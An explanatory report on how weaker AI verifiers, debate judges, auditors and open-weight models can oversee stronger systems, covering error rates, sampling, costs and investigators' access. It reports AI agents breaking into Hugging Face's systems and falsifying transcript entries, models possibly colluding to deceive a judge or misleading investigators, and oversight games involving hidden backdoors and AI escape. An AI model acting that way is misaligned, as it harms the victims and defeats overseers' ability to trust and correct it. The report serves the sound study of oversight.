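The cheap models did as well as GPT-6 Sol when they were given the source, but did worse when they had to follow an argument or apply a list of instructions. Checking 2,675 answers against their sources cost $0.09 with Perplexity's Decider, the best decision model for that task, and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol.

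Two checkers with equal scores can make very different mistakes. On the task with supplied sources, Decider missed 31.5% of the flawed answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If a journalist checked 1,000 answers from an agency's chatbot, 100 of them flawed, Decider would miss about 32 flawed answers and raise about 29 false alarms. GPT-6 Sol would miss about 6 and raise about 259. GPT-6 Sol would be better for a newsroom with enough staff to read every flagged answer, and Decider for a reporter who works alone.

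Hobbs and Hinson found a similar pattern in a sample of 2,992 claims. Two cheap decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, while a frontier model got about 80% of each right. The cheap models were especially bad at catching a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct summary of a long news article. Across the full benchmark, the better of the two caught only 21 of 57 such summaries, while a system that combined all three models and split claims into parts caught 33. That system, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, wasn't significantly more accurate overall than the frontier model alone.

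Model strength matters more when the checker has to find the evidence. In *OpenFC* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 44% of claims correctly without tools and 65% with them, while the small Qwen3-8B got 36% and 50%. Tools widened the gap between the two models from 8 percentage points to 15, although the small model with tools beat the large one without them.

Some documents also need more interpretation. *RefVerifier* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a scientific paper supports a statement that cites it. GPT-5.6 Terra did better than the smaller models at every level of reasoning effort, although the test had only 100 claims. Even when given the relevant passages and using high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 Nano was right only 65% of the time. A small model may therefore struggle to catch legal filings that misdescribe real cases.

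A good verifier can also make a weak generator more useful by sending back answers that fail. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), this raised the share of clinical notes that passed an automatic check from 26.8% to 83.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is a way to help a judge check claims that would be too difficult or slow to check alone. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person reads the arguments and picks a side. Each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. Suppose an agency's model claims that all 4,000 refusal letters gave a reason. If an opposing model finds one that didn't, the judge only has to read that letter.

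Debate doesn't work if the honest debater can't find the flaw. Suppose a bank's model supports a risk estimate with a chain of 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37%. The supervisor's model may rightly flag the estimate as suspect because its own calculation gives a different result. But if it can't identify which step is wrong, the judge has to weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The judge could reject any long argument that is too hard to check, but would then reject some that are correct.

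Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and Kenton and colleagues' *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate with language models. According to Engels and colleagues, both studies found that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate.

Engels and colleagues then used a version of Kenton and colleagues' method to compare judges and debaters of different strengths. The debaters argued for three rounds, and the judge couldn't look up the article that contained the answer. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were little or no more successful against the judge. On the fourth, capability made little difference for judges or debaters.

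A better judge seems to help more than a better debater hurts, which is encouraging for neutral deciders. But Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes, and that some positions may be easier to defend whether or not they are true. A resident who disputes an agency's decision may also have a weaker debater than the agency. Even a good judge can't consider evidence that the resident's model missed, unless the judge has the power and time to investigate.

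### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths act as overseers and evaders in four games, including debate. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the evader's general ability were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
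| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest, but the estimates don't show that it copes better with a large gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. In all four games, success tends to fall as the gap grows.

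The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Each step is easier than having the trusted model check the strongest one directly, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success.

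The games also differed in who gained more from greater ability. In Mafia, both roles improved, but overseers improved faster. In Wargames, only overseers improved. In Backdoor Code, evaders improved much faster than overseers, so an overseer who upgraded at the same pace as the evader would fall behind. Stronger evaders did better because they more often wrote hidden functions that worked. Their working functions were no harder to spot, which differs from what Zhou and colleagues found for wrong answers in math, perhaps because many of the hidden functions were simple enough to be obvious to a person.

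These percentages come from lines fitted to simplified games between models that are now old, and in Wargames another language model decided what happened. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat them as the chance of catching a dishonest bank. But the differences between the games are a good reason to test a tool on the actual task before paying for a stronger model.

### Models that make the same mistakes

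An overseer with several cheap models might try to match one strong model by letting them vote. This works well if their mistakes are independent. Three checkers that each miss 20% of errors would then all miss a given error only 0.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they would all miss it 20% of the time, and the extra checkers would add nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, 100 people had given their own answers, and Kohli treated the most common one as correct. The number of independent votes that a group of k models is worth is

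k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the models' mistakes. It was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Three such models would be worth about 1.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Agreement between the models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

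Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings that the models share. But the result was similar on two other sets of sentences and on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap decision models and large language models also tend to be wrong on the same items. On one dataset, all four judges were wrong on the same 60% or so of items, so even someone who always picked the best of their answers would be right only about 40% of the time.

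Combining models can still help a little. Liu and colleagues passed their best decision model's least confident answers to other decision models. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds of error, although they chose the best settings on the same items they tested on.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem for an overseer whose model resembles the institution's. If an agency's model misreads an income rule, a related model may misread it the same way and approve the decision. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which verification worked especially well when the verifier came from a different model family. But Kohli's nine models shared many mistakes even though they came from seven families, so a different kind of check may help more than another model. The overseer could run a program that applies the income rule, or write to the applicant to ask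 whether the recorded income is right, and either check is unlikely to repeat the model's mistake.

### When a weak verifier is enough

A weak verifier has a good chance of being enough when the claim is precise, the evidence is complete and available, and each part can be checked separately without solving the whole problem again. It also helps if one failed part disproves the claim. An overseer can often replace a broad claim with several narrower ones, some of which have these properties. The table shows such narrower claims for the broad claim that an agency treated applicants fairly when it refused them in March.

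| Narrower claim | What the verifier needs | Is a weak verifier enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal letter gave a reason | All the letters | Yes, in most cases |
| Each reason matches the applicant's file | The letters and files | Often, if a person reviews the flagged cases |
| Nobody over the income limit got an exception without an explanation | Complete files and the limit | Yes, if the income and any exception are clearly recorded |
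| Officials judged similar excuses in the same way | The files and an agreed meaning of "similar" | Probably not without a person or a stronger model |

An overseer who can't check every file could check a random sample. But if the agency has withheld the worst cases, a weak verifier could approve every letter it receives and still miss them. A stronger model might do no better, since the remaining letters may show no sign that any are missing. The overseer could instead compare the number of letters with the number of refusals in a record the agency can't alter, such as figures it has already reported to the federal government.

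## Auditing firms and agencies that run on AI

Suppose a state auditor wants to know how often an agency's software wrongly refuses people food assistance. The auditor has to obtain the case files, choose which to examine, estimate the error rate, and get the agency to explain its mistakes. AI can do much of the reading but is less help in obtaining the files.

### How many decisions to check

If a share p of all decisions are faulty, the probability that a random sample of n decisions contains no faults is

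(1 − p)^n.

If 1% of an agency's decisions are faulty, an auditor who recognizes every fault needs to check 299 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That number is almost the same whether the agency made ten thousand decisions or ten million. An auditor using a model that catches only 80% of faults would find one in 0.8% of cases instead of 1%, and so would need 373 cases, only 74 more. A larger sample can make up for a weaker model, provided the model has some chance of catching each kind of fault.

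False alarms create a lot of work for auditors. Suppose a checker flags 80% of faulty decisions and 5% of sound ones, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are faulty. It will flag 80 faulty decisions and 495 sound ones, so about six out of seven flags will be wrong. Someone has to read all 575 files to remove the false alarms, which the agency could otherwise use to discredit the audit. A stronger model that flagged only 1% of sound decisions would raise 99 false alarms. At half an hour per file, that would save about 200 hours.

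Finding one fault shows that the software makes mistakes, but not how many. If the auditor reads 299 files and finds three faults, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The auditor could also estimate the rate from the checker's flags, using

(share flagged − false alarm rate)/(catch rate − false alarm rate).

In the example above, the checker flags 5.75% of decisions, and an auditor who knows the checker's error rates can correctly work out that 1% of decisions are faulty. If the auditor believed the false alarm rate was 4%, the same flags would imply a fault rate of 2.3%, and at 6% they would imply a rate below zero. It is safer to have people read a random sample to estimate the fault rate.

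Random sampling is inefficient when the faults are concentrated in one group. Suppose refugees make up 2% of applicants, and the software gets half of their cases wrong and everyone else's right. A random sample of 299 cases would include only about six refugees. An auditor who suspected the problem would have a 97% chance of finding a fault by checking five refugees' files. A tip from a legal aid office might therefore save more work than a better AI model.

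### When the institution controls the evidence

These calculations assume that the auditor samples from a complete set of records. If the agency removes 90 of the 100 faulty files first, a sample of 299 has only a 26% chance of containing a faulty file. An auditor who found none and assumed the records were complete would wrongly conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of decisions were faulty.

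An institution can also hand over everything but adjust its faults so that the checker misses them, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Suppose a bank keeps adjusting its loan classifications until the supervisor's checker flags only 5% of the faulty ones, the same rate at which it flags sound ones. If 1% of classifications are faulty, the supervisor would need to check about 6,000 for a 95% chance of flagging even one fault. The checker would also raise about 300 false alarms, and because the two rates are equal, a flag would be no evidence of a fault.

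A stronger checker could help, at least until the bank learned to evade it too. The supervisor could also keep the checker secret, change it between audits, and have people read some of the files it didn't flag.

To guard against missing files, the auditor should draw the sample personally and test whether the agency's list is complete. For example, a legal aid office might have refusal letters from 100 clients. If all 100 cases appear on the agency's list, the agency has probably left out fewer than 3% of cases like these. The test is less informative about people who never sought legal help.

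### Testing an explanation

When the auditor asks why the software refused someone, a language model can write a convincing answer even if it isn't the real reason. If the agency says that the applicant's income was too high, the auditor can test this by lowering the income in a copy of the file and running the case again. If the software still refuses, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

A model doesn't have to be very capable to do this, but it needs access to the version of the software that made the decision. An agency that has since replaced that version may be unable to provide it.

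### What reporters needed in Rotterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning system, built by the consultancy Accenture, to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. Officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the data on each person included their address, mental health history and hobbies. According to an account published by the Pulitzer Center, a city alderman said there was no bias in the system's inputs or outputs.

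Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, spent two years trying to get the system's code, training data and model file. It obtained the source code in an earlier investigation with a Dutch public broadcaster. But training code doesn't contain what the model learned, so it isn't enough to reproduce anyone's score. Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED later obtained the trained model and its data through negotiations under freedom-of-information law. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that Rotterdam officials also sent reporters key information by accident, and that most municipalities were less forthcoming.

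With the model and data, the reporters could reconstruct the system and test how personal characteristics affected the scores. They found that the system was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender, according to a summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told them it was essentially "random guessing" (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

Lighthouse published these findings about a week before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the investigation didn't depend on anything like today's frontier models. The delay came from getting the files. The city had already paused the system in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results.

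In Denmark, researchers who studied the benefits agency's fraud-control algorithms between 2022 and 2024 also met resistance. When the researchers asked NNIT, a company that develops some of the algorithms, about its contracts, it cited confidentiality, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. NNIT also didn't disclose whether it had checked for risks to human rights before taking the work. A stronger AI model would not have given the researchers the information that NNIT withheld.

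Overseers can detect disparities in a system's results without seeing inside it. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the risk scores of criminal defendants in Florida with whether they were later charged with new crimes. Among those who weren't, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. The company that produced the scores replied that they were equally accurate for both groups, so the dispute was partly about what fairness means. This method still requires records of scores and outcomes, and it can't show exactly how the system produced a disparity.

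In all three cases, access seems to have limited the investigators more than the strength of their tools did. But none of the investigators compared weak and strong models on the same records, and ordinary statistical methods can handle records of that kind.

### How METR read more than a million log entries

Auditors need more than access when the records are too long for people to read. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI. The agreement excluded other questions, such as whether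 the incident was part of a broader pattern.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. These entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

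At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of each message's author. It concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, however, so they captured only a little over 90% of the activity. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests.

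The three investigators couldn't read all the records in six days, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search them and pick out passages to read. This used about $400,000 worth of computation, which OpenAI provided free. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its behavior look more innocent than it was.

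METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that without AI the investigation would have been impossible in the time available. A weaker model would probably have made more mistakes, although METR didn't test this. Speed also mattered, and OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit.

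OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but acknowledges that a desire not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

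### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to external auditors or evaluators.

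Anthropic first named Accenture, the consultancy that built Rotterdam's algorithm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

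In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), with Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo's terms come from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and from Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

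| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to employees | Employees may share most information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not pre-approved |
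| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

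One of the four claims Apollo will examine is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. That claim covers every use of every model, so Apollo needs both broad access to the records and a good way to search them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator at OpenAI can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

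Employees may also be wary of talking. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to a repost of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

By late November, the pledges had produced more access than findings. METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's latest risk report on October 20 and November 5, but it had published similar reviews before the pledges. The terms for publishing have improved more clearly. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, whereas Anthropic now can't block METR's reports. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio,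 still need the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares its program to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while an AI company admits evaluators voluntarily and could stop.

### When an overseer needs the firm's own model

An overseer has to run the audited firm's own model to find out how it behaves in a new situation or whether it would repeat a disputed decision. Running a more capable model wouldn't answer these questions. METR couldn't run the internal OpenAI research model behind about 95% of the agents it investigated, so it could study only what the model had already done. OpenAI said it had also restricted its own researchers' access to that model.

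Another model may work just as well for reading records. People can read 299 benefit files themselves or use a cheap model to help. Reading a million entries in unfamiliar shorthand probably requires a strong model, but that model could come from another developer unless the audited firm won't let the records leave its own systems.

An auditor that relies on the audited firm's model gives the firm some control over the audit. Safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol hindered METR's analysis until OpenAI switched them off, and OpenAI also decided how fast the investigators could work. The model may also have the faults that the auditor is looking for. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

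An auditor can measure some of this risk by adding cases with known faults to the records. If the model finds 40 out of 50, its catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 66% and 90%. The planted cases need to look real, since a model that could tell them apart from the others could behave well only on those. The auditor could also have a model from a different developer reread some of the records, and have people read a random sample of what both models rated unimportant.

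METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably pay for the computation for another investigation of this size. But if the company refuses to share an unreleased model or private records, METR can't buy access and would need a law or an enforceable contract to get it.

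## Falling prices and extra computation

METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computation, far more than a local newspaper or residents' group could pay. The same work will probably cost much less within a few years, because the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. But running the most capable models on difficult problems has become more expensive, and open-weight models are still several months behind them.

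### Last year's ability gets cheaper

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research organization Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold decline according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

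That example is far from typical, since a price that falls 13-fold a year drops only about 47-fold in 18 months. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch found that costs fall by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32% a quarter after two years. At the faster rate, costs fall 650-fold in 18 months, close to the o3 example. The slower rate is nearly fivefold a year. Many civic tasks probably need the older abilities, which have already become cheap.

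Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI earlier tracked the price per token and found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. But a model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it writes thousands of them before answering. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given level of performance fell about five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. They attribute roughly a threefold annual decline to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition. For software engineering they had only 13 data points, too few to establish that the price fell at all.

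Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in a price index that covers models across the market. The price per token, adjusted for capability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. It did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu's first version, from August 2026, also reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch identified as the cheapest for their performance, so they can't be used to test Epoch's estimate.

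Zhu found that the posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all the savings came from new models. A charity would pay $395,000 for Claude Opus 5 to answer 100,000 benefits questions. The table shows how that cost could change in a year.

| What the charity does | Decline in a year | New bill |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same model (Zhu) | 7% | $367,000 |
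| Pays the market's going rate for the same ability (Zhu) | 40% | $237,000 |
| Switches to the best value (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5-fold to 10-fold | $40,000–79,000 |
| Switches to the cheapest adequate model (Roodman) | 13-fold | $30,000 |

None of these studies covers benefits advice, so the charity shouldn't base its budget on them. Developers may also tune models to popular benchmarks, so a cheap model could match Claude Opus 5's score on a science exam and still give worse advice about SNAP. The charity would have to test each replacement on its own questions, which takes staff time.

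### This year's best gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark. That cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, although the estimate rests on only five to seven record holders per benchmark. This can happen even as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

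Gundlach and colleagues found that performance on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of a run constant. Spending made much less difference on the math and software benchmarks. They warn that if costs keep rising, access to the best models may become concentrated among users with large budgets.

Most people can still afford to ask a frontier model a single question. Claude Opus 5 costs about $4 per benefits question, but at that price an auditor would need $40,000 to run it on 10,000 case files. The most intensive uses cost far more. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

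Epoch AI argues that reasoning may not stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so quickly. That will help a newspaper that wants to repeat METR's investigation three years from now, but not a regulator that has to keep up with a bank's best model this year.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been, on average, four months behind the best closed models since January. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private. The gap on Epoch's combined index of capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

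Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models on cybersecurity, which gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download models with the same capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On long simulated attacks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

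Later estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (published in September 2026) and six to seven months for cyber tasks (published in October). These estimates show that a four-month average can be wrong for a particular task. They don't show that the lag is growing, because the tests are different.

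Benefits advice seems closer to the average. By mid-October the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro had slightly passed the best score in Vals AI's June study. People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer because the strongest open-weight models are usually too large. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### Why a constant lag never brings parity

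If open-weight models stay exactly four months behind closed models, and a closed model first gives reliable benefits advice in March, an open-weight model will do so in July. The same delay applies to every later standard, so a person who uses open-weight models will eventually have one that meets any fixed standard closed models meet. But by July the closed models will have had another four months to improve. A bank that uses one will still have a stronger model than a supervisor who uses an open-weight model, even as the supervisor's model meets more standards.

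In a June 2026 comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a combined index, the level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. Someone whose task required a score of 50 could use GLM-5.2 and ignore the difference, but someone competing against the best model would have been nine points behind.

More efficient methods don't remove the lag, because the leading developers can use them too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites research showing that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 97.7% less computation. That let many more people build a classifier as good as AlexNet, but it also let a company with a large budget build a much better one. The lagging side catches up only if the leader slows down or there is little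 room left to improve at the task, as in Connect Four once both players are nearly perfect.

### Spending more computation on one answer

Someone who can't get a better model can give a weaker one more test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering. One way is to have the model reason for longer, working through intermediate steps, and perhaps checking and correcting them, before it answers. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that developers train reasoning models to do this, and that the models' accuracy on many tasks rises as users spend more on running them.

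Another way is to attempt the whole task several times and choose one of the results. A third way, called search, is to choose between partial answers along the way. To draft an insurance appeal, for example, a program could have the model propose five arguments, score them, develop the best two, and drop one of those if it conflicts with the medical record. Search wastes less computation on answers that start badly, but it can discard a good argument that looked weak at first.

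If a model has a probability p of answering correctly each time and its attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one right answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that is right 20% of the time has an 89% chance of giving at least one right answer in ten attempts. The table shows this chance for three models.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
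| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Attempts by the same model usually aren't independent, though. A model that averages 20% could be getting the same one in five questions right every time and the rest wrong, in which case ten attempts would be no better than one.

### Why more attempts don't fix a bad check

Ten attempts that include one right answer are useful only if someone can tell which one is right. Choosing the most common answer helps if right answers are more common than any particular wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer from eleven independent attempts raises accuracy to 75% for a model that is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to about 1% for a model that is right 20% of the time.

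A verifier can choose among the answers instead, but its mistakes limit how accurate the accepted answers are. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers from the model that is right 20% of the time, it will accept 190 of the 200 right ones and 160 of the 800 wrong ones, so only 54% of the accepted answers are right. Making 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000 would produce ten times as many accepted answers, but still 54% of them would be right.

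If the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

ap/(ap + b(1 − p)).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so getting more reliable answers requires a better model or a better verifier. With the same verifier, a model that is right 60% of the time would raise reliability from 54% to 88%. Keeping the weak model but using a verifier that accepts only 5% of wrong answers would raise it to 83%.

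Extra attempts can make the results worse when some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half. Its average is still 20%, and 54% of the answers that the verifier accepts on the first attempt are right. But if the user keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, even the questions the model can't solve eventually get an accepted answer, and only 38% of the final answers are right. A claimant would be better off if the tool stopped after a few attempts and referred them to an adviser.

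Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described this limit in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), using programming problems. They used a limited set of tests to choose between attempts, then checked the chosen programs more thoroughly. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the limited tests and still be wrong, so no number of attempts let a weak model match a single attempt by a strong enough model. When they also counted a wrong program as worse than no program, the best number of attempts could be less than ten.

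Repeated attempts work much better when there is an exact way to check the results. For example, a program can have an AI tool redraft a court filing until every case it cites appears in a legal database.

### Small models with more computation

Snell and colleagues' *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) provided early evidence that extra computation could substitute for model size. It compared a small model with one 14 times larger on math problems, giving both the same total computation. The small model could do better on problems it sometimes solved without extra computation. On the hardest problems, extra attempts and revisions helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of computation.

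Newer results follow a similar pattern. In the health study described earlier, writing and merging several drafts helped a model with 3 billion parameters but mostly made a smaller one worse.

AISI measured how far models got in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network as they used up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to carry out such a long plan. An auditor using AI to trace money through dozens of accounts might meet the same problem, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Redwood Research finds that as tasks get longer, AI becomes less likely to succeed, but when it does succeed, it is more likely to cost much less than a human worker.

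The weaker models were much cheaper on tasks within their ability. On tasks where both models always succeeded, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 71 DeepSeek runs cost about as much as one Claude run. AISI's results don't show how far the best of those 71 runs would get, but on average DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it was released.

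### Does extra computation help the weaker side?

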